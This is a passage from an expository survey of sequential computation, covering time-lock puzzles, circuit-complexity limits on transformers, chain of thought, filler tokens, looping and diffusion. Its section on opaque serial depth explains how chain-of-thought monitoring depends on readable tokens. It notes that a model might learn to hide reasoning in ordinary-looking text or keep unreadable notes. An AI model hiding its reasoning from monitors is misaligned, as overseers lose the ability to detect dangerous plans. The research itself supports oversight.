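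*FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not break RSA-2048. RSA-2048 uses a modulus of the same length as LCS35, so there is no public evidence that puzzles of that size can be solved without the delay. A factoring method that needs less computation would threaten puzzles with shorter moduli first. If the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system in use, it may not affect repeated squaring. Switching to the post-quantum standards would not protect the puzzles, because those standards cover keys and signatures and contain no delay function.

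### Sequential for one solver, short for another

The maker and the solver of a time-lock puzzle compute the same function from the same starting number, but the maker needs about 2,100 multiplications and the solver needs 80 trillion. The maker can use a shorter method because they know the factors of the modulus n. That method exists for every such n, even if no one knows the factors, so the task is sequential only for solvers who can't find them.

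Some delays are possible only because the solver lacks this knowledge. In *Generic-Group Delay Functions Require Hidden-Order Groups*, Rotem, Segev and Shahaf (2020) studied delay functions that repeatedly combine elements of a *group*, a set with a multiplication-like operation. They proved that a delay function using only this operation isn't secure in a cyclic group, one that a single element generates, if the solver knows how many elements the group has. The number 60 plays a similar role in the toy puzzle, since it is the number of remainders mod 77 that share no factor with 77. An iterated random function, by contrast, has no hidden structure to discover, so the only way to have the answer early is to have followed the chain already.

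When a task has hidden structure, many workers may be able to help by searching for it, just as an insight can shorten a research project. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes compared with the length of the chain. For LCS35, following the chain took far less work than factoring n. The organisers of a 2019 programming contest set a copy of the puzzle with a modulus that was easy to factor. In *Time Capsule*, Goulov and ice (2019) report that they recognised the puzzle, tried factoring the modulus, and then used Euler's theorem to get the answer without the long chain of squarings.

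## What a transformer can work out in a single pass

A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, does a huge number of calculations to produce each word, but the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before is short. It processes every position in the text at the same time, through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is.

### A wide and shallow machine

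A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers that also records its position. Each layer then updates all the lists at once, in two stages. The first stage, *attention*, compares the list at each position with those at other positions and takes a weighted average of them, with the most weight on the best matches. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the second stage, a small network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token.

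GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and processes up to 2,048 tokens. Processing a million tokens with the same 96 layers would take far more computation, but information would still go through only 96 rounds of attention in a single pass.

An older design, the *recurrent network*, reads tokens one at a time and updates a summary after each, so its longest chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the text. Training is slow because each update has to wait for the one before. A transformer can train on all positions of a text at once. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest that this advantage limits what a transformer can compute, and that any network as easy to parallelise will have similar limits.

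### Why a single pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce everything a transformer computes in a single pass. A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

Their main assumption is that precision is limited. For an input of n tokens, each position may store only a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to point to a few other positions but too little to hold the whole text.

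Let h<sub>j</sub> be the list at position j, and let s(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>) measure how well positions i and j match. Attention computes

a<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (s(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>) / Z<sub>i</sub>) h<sub>j</sub>

where Z<sub>i</sub> is the sum of all the match scores for position i, so that the weights add up to 1.

The proof uses two building blocks. The first is a look-up table, which can compute any function of c log₂ n bits in three layers. Such a function has only n<sup>c</sup> possible inputs, so after a layer of NOT gates, the circuit can use a separate AND gate to recognise each input. For each output bit, an OR gate then combines the outputs of the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. The second building block is addition of n short numbers, with rounding, which threshold circuits can do in a constant number of layers, k.

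One transformer layer then becomes a circuit as follows.

1. Look up the match score for every pair of positions (3 layers).
2. Add the scores for each position to get Z<sub>i</sub> (k layers).
3. Look up every weighted term in the average (3 layers).
4. Add the terms (k layers).
5. Look up what the small network does with the result at each position (3 layers).

Turning the tokens into their first lists takes another 3 layers, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit with 3 + (9 + 2k)d layers. For 96 transformer layers, that is 867 + 192k circuit layers, regardless of the input's length.

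Nobody could build this circuit for a real model, because a complete look-up table for one position would have 2<sup>65,536</sup> entries if each position stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. The theorem still holds because the table doesn't grow with the input, which is the only condition on its size.

The circuits for different input lengths also follow a simple rule. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a machine with memory proportional to log n can write out the circuit for inputs of length n, provided that computing the transformer's own functions takes no more memory than that.

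Earlier proofs covered simpler kinds of attention. If each position copies from a single other position instead of averaging, transformers can compute only functions in AC0, which does not include majority. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, traces how later proofs allowed realistic averaging and required simpler rules for generating the circuits. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal strengthened their own result by showing that a question about any one gate or wire can be answered in time of only about log n. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) then showed that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits in each value grows as any polynomial in n, so low precision does not cause the limit.

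The theorem gives an upper limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, and a particular transformer may fall well short of it. The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a model could still solve all short cases of a problem beyond that limit, or most long ones. A model that reads back its own output can carry out more steps in sequence, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

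If TC0 differs from P, no transformer can answer in one pass every question about what follows from a set of if-then rules, because that problem is P-complete. A task in NC1, a class contained in P, gives a sharper test of the limit.

### Following five shuffled cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a text lists swaps between the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. Working out where the ball ends up is an example of *state tracking*, or following how a situation changes through a sequence of updates. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), shuffles of five objects are a natural test case because other state-tracking tasks of this kind can be converted into them.

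If two cups are swapped repeatedly, a ball under one of them ends up where it started when the number of swaps is even, and threshold gates can count swaps. Three or four cups take several rounds of counting, but the number of rounds stays the same however many swaps there are. Nobody knows a similar method for five cups. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five cups through a series of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1.

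His proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. Let shuffle A move every cup along the loop 1→2→3→4→5→1, so that the cup in place 1 goes to place 2, and so on. Let shuffle B use the loop 1→3→5→4→2→1. Doing A, doing B, undoing A and then undoing B moves the cups along a third loop, 1→3→2→5→4→1. If we leave out A and its undoing, B and its undoing cancel, and every cup stays in place. The same happens if we leave out B and its undoing. The cups therefore move only if both A and B take place, which makes the sequence an AND gate.

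The result is again a loop through all five places, so it can serve as A or B in a larger gate. For a NOT gate, we add a final shuffle that undoes the loop, so the cups move exactly when they would otherwise have stayed. Each level of AND gates makes the list of shuffles four times as long, so a circuit with ten levels becomes a list of about a million shuffles. For a circuit of logarithmic depth, the list has polynomial length. The construction fails with four cups, because three levels of nesting always bring every cup back to its starting place.

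If TC0 circuits could follow five cups through lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. If the classes are not equal, every transformer with a fixed number of layers must make mistakes on some long lists, though we can't tell from this argument how long those lists have to be.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found the same structure in more familiar tasks. A Python program can swap the entries of a five-item list, and five people in a story can trade coins. In chess, a rook and four queens can stand in for the cups, with a fixed series of moves for each shuffle. If the record gives only the squares each piece moves from and to, working out the final board is at least as hard as following the cups. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

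Their main result is about *state-space models*, an alternative to transformers that appears to work through a text one token at a time. Such a model has a state h, which it updates with each token x:

h<sub>i</sub> = A<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i−1</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

Although each state depends on the previous one, the formula uses only multiplication and addition. Expanded, h<sub>i</sub> is a sum with one term for each token so far, and each term is multiplied by all the matrices A that came after its token. In S4, every A is the same, so these products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A changes from token to token but is diagonal, so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product, so a fixed number of such layers has the same limit as a transformer.

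In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, neither transformers nor these state-space models, with a fixed number of layers, learned to compose shuffles of five objects. A simple recurrent network learned it with one layer, as did a modified state-space model whose matrix depends on the current token and need not be diagonal. Matrix multiplication is associative, so computers can still run the modified model in parallel, but the number of rounds grows with log n.

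### What a little more depth buys

A layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so a state that depends on the previous state must appear at least one layer above it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how successive updates move the state up through the layers until none are left. A 96-layer model that worked only this way could follow at most about 96 updates.

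The climb through the layers can cause mistakes much sooner. In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said that the bank very likely had an ATM. The researchers point to experiments on another model, Gemma 2, in which the river meaning emerged only in the upper layers, so the lower layers could not use it when processing later words. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

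However, a transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs instead of following them one at a time. Each layer combines the results of the layer below. In 2023 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed how shallow transformers can simulate finite automata with shortcuts of this kind.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can simulate every finite automaton, and decide whether two points in a network are connected, if their number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, transformers with a fixed number of layers can do neither. The depth that trained transformers needed to simulate automata was close to what the theory predicts.

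This makes the limit on cups much less important in practice. If each doubling of the list takes one layer, 20 layers are enough for a million shuffles. Even if each doubling takes four layers, 80 are enough, which is fewer than GPT-3 had. A model with a fixed number of layers must still fail on long enough texts, but these may be far longer than any it will ever read. Deduction from rules with several premises is different, because nobody knows a general way to compress long chains of such rules.

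Mozer and colleagues add that the log-depth proof shows only that suitable settings of the network exist. Training may not find them.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

The argument about cups depends on the unproved claim that TC0 and NC1 differ. Theorists can avoid relying on unproved claims if they also restrict how much information a transformer can store at each position.

Suppose a text lists the supervisor of each of n people, then lists each person's closest friend, and finally asks for the closest friend of Ann's supervisor. With one layer of attention, the final position has to choose what to look for before it knows who Ann's supervisor is. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

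H(d + 1)p < n log n

H is the number of *attention heads*, separate attention computations that run side by side, d is the length of the list at each position, and p is the number of bits in each number. The left side is how much information the final position can receive from the list of friends, since each head delivers d numbers and a total weight. The right side is the number of bits needed to specify everyone's friend. If the final position receives too few bits, two different lists of friends have the same effect on it, and the model must answer wrongly about at least one of them. A layer with 8 heads, 512 numbers per position and 16-bit precision reaches this limit at about 5,300 people.

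A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can find the supervisor and the second can look up the friend. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that similar limits exist for every fixed number of layers. To compose L functions in sequence over n tokens, a standard language model with L layers needs lists whose length grows at least as fast as some positive power of n. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, so extra width can replace a missing layer only in very large amounts.

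The order of the text matters too. Chen and colleagues describe a task that is hard for a transformer when each position can read only what came before it. An exponentially shallower and smaller transformer can solve the same task if every position can read the whole text.

This theorem does not separate TC0 from NC1, because composing a fixed number of functions takes only a fixed number of look-ups. The problem is therefore in TC0, and a sufficiently wide transformer can solve it. The theorem may also have little effect on current models if the power of n is small. At n<sup>0.1</sup>, a million tokens would require lists of only about four numbers.

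### Deduction without writing anything down

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) tests how many steps of deduction trained transformers can carry out in one pass. Each problem gave up to 30 statements, some of them facts, along with rules of one to three premises, and asked whether a particular statement followed. The training problems took at most six rounds of applying the rules to answer. To remove giveaways such as the number of rules, Vompa and Tammet added near-copies of the problems with the opposite answer. They trained each model both to answer directly and to write out a derivation first.

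The table gives accuracy on problems from a different generator than the one used in training. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Layers | Up to 6 rounds, direct | Up to 6 rounds, written out | 7 to 12 rounds, direct | 7 to 12 rounds, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
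| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Adding layers closed the gap between direct and written answers on problems as deep as those in training, but not on deeper ones. Widening the model helped less. With 8 layers, going from 4 attention heads to 16 raised direct accuracy on the shallower problems from 85.7% to 90.6%, while doubling the number of layers raised it to 96.6%.

The 8-layer model reached its answers differently depending on how many premises each rule had. Vompa and Tammet measured how strongly the list at each layer favoured the correct answer. When every rule had one premise, the number of layers the model took to settle on the answer was about log₂ of the number of rounds, or three layers for six rounds. This is faster than one step per layer and fits the doubling method for one-premise rules. With three premises per rule, it took about as many layers as rounds.

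Smaller models show the same contrast. On six-round problems, two-layer models scored about 85% when rules had one premise and 59% when they had three. With doubling, two layers can cover only four rounds, so the models probably reached 85% partly by using statistical clues.

Adding layers helped only when the training data included written derivations. Without them, a 32-layer model scored 61.6% on the shallower problems, slightly below the 8-layer model's 65.6%. Even with derivations, models needed far more layers than rounds to answer directly as reliably as they did when writing out the derivation. On this set of problems, only models with at least 48 layers kept direct accuracy within one percentage point of written accuracy at every problem depth up to six rounds. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the models mix the two methods, but don't have a full explanation.

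Open models with around 30 billion parameters and no special training for the task fell to chance accuracy on the same kind of problems at just two rounds when they had to answer directly. Qwen 3 stayed above 90% when it could write out its reasoning. Models with enough layers for a deduction therefore don't necessarily learn to do it without writing out the steps.

### Failures that depth does not explain

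In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. They trained 4-layer transformers on 19 kinds of task, using up to 65,536 examples and inputs of up to 256 items, and counted a task as solved at 90% accuracy after correcting for guessing. TC0 allows transformers to solve 17 of the tasks, but its predictions matched the small transformers' results on only 10 of the 19.

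Majority was easy to learn, and models trained on up to 32 items still solved it with 256. But the same kind of network could not learn parity even for 8 items, although parity is also in TC0 and is equivalent to tracking two cups as they are swapped. With the largest training set, accuracy was at most 59.1% even on the training examples. Altabaa and colleagues suspect this is because flipping any bit changes the answer. Earlier theoretical work found that this sensitivity makes good settings of the network isolated and hard for training to reach.

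Chains of look-ups were also hard to learn. The 4-layer transformers learned a single look-up at every input length, learned two in a row only for the shortest inputs, and did not learn three in a row. Binary addition, which is in AC0, worked only for small numbers. More training data still improved accuracy on longer ones, which again suggests that the difficulty is in learning.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 of the tasks to five large language models with reasoning turned off. With 128 items, the models reliably solved only tasks that require detecting whether a particular item is present. They failed at majority, which the small transformers had learned. A task's membership in TC0 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model can do it.

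Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, apply Barrington's theorem to image models. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron combine in the same way as the shuffles of five cups that take an even number of swaps. They argue that an image model of fixed depth therefore cannot represent rotations in three dimensions faithfully, and they report that such models' internal representations get worse as more rotations are combined. But Barrington's theorem is about combining a list of shuffles, and an image model sees only the object's final orientation, so the theorem doesn't show that the model's task is hard.

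A video of a shell game shows every swap. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) proves that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is NC1-complete. If the objects look different, the final frame is enough to tell which is which.

They then tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on 100 short videos, each with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All scored close to the one-third expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. The theorem cannot explain this, because it applies only to long sequences with at least five objects. Most models were nearly perfect when nothing moved, but a single swap lowered their accuracy substantially. Models that wrote out their reasoning often listed the wrong swaps, so much of the difficulty was seeing which objects had moved.

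Training on answers alone didn't help either. After 60 passes through 500 videos, a small model was still no more accurate than chance. Liu and Lee had more success with Molmo2, which could already trace objects through a video. They trained it on 300 text examples to write down the object's coordinates every half second before it answered, and its accuracy rose from near chance to 91%.

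## How written reasoning and repeated layers add sequential steps

A transformer writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a model writes intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs its layers 1,000 times, so it can carry out a computation about 96,000 layers deep.

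Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. A result that first appears in the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token. A token carries little information, about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

### Simulating a computer one token at a time

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit by writing about one token per gate. The gates are in an order that puts each one after the gates that feed it. Each pass then does the same small job:

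1. The current position's list of numbers includes the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs.
2. Attention looks up the values of those inputs, which are already in the text.
3. The small network at that position applies the gate.
4. The model writes the result, 0 or 1, and reads it back.

The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because the bottom layer can read each value after the transformer writes it down. But the circuit is built into the model, so this theorem allows a different transformer for each input length.

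Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a single transformer can simulate a Turing machine on inputs of every length. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, so a run of t steps takes t tokens. Each token records the symbol the machine writes, its new state and the direction its head moves. The text never shows the whole tape, so the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

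With polynomially many tokens, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P, including deduction from two-premise rules. They can't solve anything else, because an ordinary computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time, and polynomially many passes still take polynomial time. This equivalence doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it does assume a slightly idealised transformer, for example one in which each attention head can spread its weight equally over only the best matches. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably too many in practice.

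These theorems show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose shuffles of five objects, do repeated squaring and evaluate circuits. On the shuffles, models without a chain mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, about what they would get by guessing one of five places. To control for the extra feedback that chains give during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Models with a real chain did much better, especially when they had few layers.

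A model can learn to write out intermediate steps without being shown them if its training problems include enough easy ones. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task in which the model is given the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, rewarded only for correct final answers, learns to write out the links one by one if enough of the problems start near the end of the chain. It can then follow longer chains than those in training. Without such easy problems, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

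### How many tokens a chain needs

Very short chains add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Suppose a chain has 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. A circuit can test all of the roughly one million possible chains at once by checking whether each token in a chain is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes. In general, a chain of c log<sub>2</sub> n binary tokens has n<sup>c</sup> possibilities, so a polynomial-size circuit can test them all in a constant number of layers. Li and colleagues used this argument to prove that, with a standard way of rounding numbers, a transformer that writes only about log n tokens can't solve anything outside TC0.

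A transformer that writes a chain of about n reasoning tokens for an input of n symbols can simulate any finite automaton, including one that tracks five shuffled cups, by writing the new state after each symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a machine can simulate a chain of that length in about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so problems that need more time than that require longer chains.

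Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum chain lengths for particular problems, again without relying on a conjecture. In their transformers, each attention head copies from a single position instead of averaging. If such a transformer computes a function with a chain much shorter than the input, then fixing a small share of the input bits, say 1%, to suitable values determines the output, whatever the other bits are. The AND of all the bits has this property, since a single 0 makes the output 0. Flipping any unfixed bit changes the parity, however, so a chain for parity must grow in proportion to the input length.

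The proof resembles the random restrictions that show AC0 circuits can't compute parity. Fixing some well-chosen input bits draws every head's attention to them, so each number in the network, and therefore each written token, depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing those bits as well determines the whole chain and the answer while leaving most of the input free.

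In Amiri and colleagues' model, every task that a finite automaton can do either is in AC0 and needs no chain of thought, or needs a chain that grows in proportion to the input's length. They also proved that multiplication, finding a median and finding a route each need a chain at least roughly as long as the input. In experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded if they wrote the running parity at least every third bit, and did worse with sparser chains.

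A long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a task is inherently sequential. Parity is easy to compute in parallel, yet these transformers need a long chain for it. Real transformers can average, so in principle they can compute parity without a chain, but Altabaa and colleagues' experiments showed that they rarely learn to.

### Filler tokens and repeated layers

Written reasoning is slow because the model has to generate each token before starting the next. One alternative is to add meaningless *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Since these are known in advance, the model can process them all at once, so they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

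Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. For example, to check whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a transformer can use one filler token for each of the million ways to choose three positions in order, counting repeats. Each token looks up its three numbers and checks their sum, and the last position detects whether any check succeeded. More complicated conditions need more layers, but the number of layers for any fixed condition doesn't depend on input length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough to track five cups through lists of shuffles of every length.

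A model can also run the same block of layers several times, with more repetitions for longer inputs. This *looping* adds depth without adding parameters. In the table, TC<sup>d</sup> is the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth proportional to (log n)<sup>d</sup>.

| Extra computation for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC0 |
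| The same, with layers repeated about (log n)<sup>d</sup> times | exactly TC<sup>d</sup> |
| The same, allowing any fixed power d | exactly NC |
| About log n written tokens | nothing outside TC0 |
| About n written tokens | every finite automaton, and some other problems |
| Polynomially many written tokens | exactly P |

Depth proportional to log n is enough for tracking cups and finding routes, so repeating layers a number of times proportional to log n is enough too. But if NC and P differ, deduction from two-premise rules needs more repetitions than any fixed power of log n.

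*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that these results hold for several kinds of attention and for models of different widths, though the class drops from TC0 to AC0 if each value has a fixed number of bits.

Repeating a model's layers can be more powerful per sequential step than writing tokens. With about log n repetitions, a model can find a route through a network, while log n written tokens leave it within TC0. Each repetition passes on the full list of numbers at every position, whereas a written token passes on only about 17 bits from the top layer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that a looped transformer can reproduce any chain of thought that involves no random choices, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

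But looping alone adds no memory, so for a long chain the model also needs blank positions to store its results. A written token provides both a new pass and a new position. Written tokens also have a practical advantage, because models already learn from text in which people write out their reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal say earlier attempts to make filler tokens useful had mixed results. In Amiri and colleagues' parity experiments, rows of dots helped much less than running parities, even when the dots outnumbered the input bits.

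### Why diffusion steps may not add depth

A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image or text remains. At each step, a network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the noisy version becomes more probable. Each step uses the previous step's result, so the process appears to add depth.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that if a diffusion model solves a problem using a TC0 network that estimates the score well enough, the problem is itself in TC0, even if the model can take unlimited steps.

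The proof builds on an earlier theorem about how quickly diffusion converges. After T steps, the gap between the model's output distribution and the right one is at most

c (d (log T)³/T + ε √(log T))

where c is a constant, d is roughly the number of dimensions in which the answer can vary, and ε is the average error in the score. The length of the input doesn't appear. If d stays fixed and ε is small enough, the same number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time on inputs of every length. A fixed number of passes through a TC0 network is still in TC0. To remove the remaining errors, a circuit can run many copies with different noise and take a majority vote. For each input length, some fixed choice of noise makes the vote correct on every input, although finding that choice might take exponentially long.

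The theorem applies only if the network estimates the score well enough. It implies that no TC0 network can do so for a problem outside TC0 whose answers keep a fixed dimension, so it wouldn't cover a diffusion model trained on such a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network that doesn't estimate the score could in principle use its steps to carry out any computation. The theorem therefore shows that accurate denoising doesn't add depth, but it doesn't rule out that repeated passes through such a network could.

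The other important condition is that d, the number of dimensions, stays fixed. This may fail when the output contains a long derivation, because d can then grow with the problem. The limit may also not apply to *masked diffusion* models, which start with hidden tokens and reveal them over several steps. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats each step as one repetition of a looped transformer with filler tokens, so the depth grows with the input if the number of steps does.

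Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that diffusion needs few steps in practice. Image quality stops improving at about 300 steps, and one language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But these tests measure general quality and include few problems that need a long chain of steps.

### Opaque serial depth

If a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, people can monitor that reasoning for signs of dangerous plans. This depends on how much the model can do between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, introduced a measure of this called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through anything readable.

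Opaque serial depth is defined in terms of a model's readable points, usually the input and output tokens. Each readable point has a shallowest circuit that computes it from earlier readable points, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these circuits. The gates may add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one number. Each circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of the model's parameters, which rules out enormous look-up tables.

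Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the sequential steps in the model's ordinary calculation, which gives an upper bound on that circuit's depth. Consider a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a simple function. The second layer takes four, because it must also add four numbers in pairs, which takes two steps. The output takes three, one for multiplication and two for addition, which brings the total to nine.

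For Google's Gemma 3 models, they worked out these bounds by hand:

| Model | Opaque serial depth at the maximum text length |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | at most 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | at most 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | at most 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | at most 11,662 |

Text length has little effect on depth, since doubling the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model. Each step is also very small, and adding up 4,096 numbers counts as 12 of them. A depth of 11,662 therefore allows far fewer than 11,662 steps of what people would call reasoning.

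Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. The program gave 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower opaque depth. The one they tested has fewer layers than Gemma 3 12B (28 compared with 48), which explains part of the difference, but it also has less depth per layer.

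Other designs can have far greater opaque depth. In a recurrent network, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some models feed a list of numbers back into the bottom layer instead of a token, which multiplies their depth by the number of times they do this. With 1,000 such steps, a model like Gemma 3 27B could reach a depth of nearly 12 million. If a model can keep unreadable notes from one conversation to the next, its opaque depth has no fixed limit.

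All these figures depend on what counts as readable, which has no precise definition. If people could interpret the lists of numbers that a model feeds back, its opaque depth would fall from 12 million to about 12,000. Conversely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training could teach a transformer to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, in which case the written tokens would no longer count as readable.

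### Removing the chain

Another way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to remove the reasoning just before the model answers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth can reach on it. The paper proves that if a transformer's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens, the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Producing the filler and then the answer takes only a fixed number of passes, and that procedure is a constant-depth circuit. The theorem therefore holds however the model was trained.

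He and colleagues tested this on lists of random shuffles of five objects, using the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the highest possible accuracy on long lists without written intermediate results is essentially the 1.7% expected from guessing. Small transformers that wrote the combined shuffle after each step were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced these intermediate results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

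The theorem explains this drop only for long lists. Accuracy also fell to chance on lists of eight, but a model with the same four layers could solve those in one pass if trained without a chain. The models that had learned to use a chain had apparently never learned to solve short lists without one.

The models trained without a chain show more directly what a single pass can do. With two layers they could follow about 8 shuffles, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. That is more than one shuffle per layer, but the number did not keep doubling with each added layer. Doubling would have raised it fourfold from two layers to four, which is close to what happened, and sixteenfold from four to eight, where it rose less than fourfold.

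In another experiment, four-layer models wrote the combined shuffle only at every k-th step, and they failed unless k was 1. He and colleagues present this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input, but a chain that records every second step also grows with the input. Four layers can combine about 30 shuffles, so the failure is more likely due to what the models learned than to a limit on depth.

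Qwen3 models also attempted the shuffling task, described as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. Without the chain, no model scored above 3%. But the models did just as badly without a chain on two similar tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve, so the limit on constant-depth computation can't be the whole explanation.

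Nobody knows how accurate models could be on mathematics tests without written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. These models had learned to answer after reading useful reasoning, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar filler.

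He and colleagues also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chain on the AIME and made the model answer at once:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The final pass evidently added little to the reasoning already in the chain. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Sentence order matters a great deal while the model is writing the chain, because each sentence can build on the last, but much less once the chain contains an answer to copy.

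*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on different kinds of test, using three models from 2024 that don't reason at length by default. Direct answers could use up to 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, a programming test. Written reasoning could use up to 2,048 tokens. Each test had 800 questions, except HumanEval, which had 164. The table gives accuracy with direct answers, then with written reasoning.

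| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
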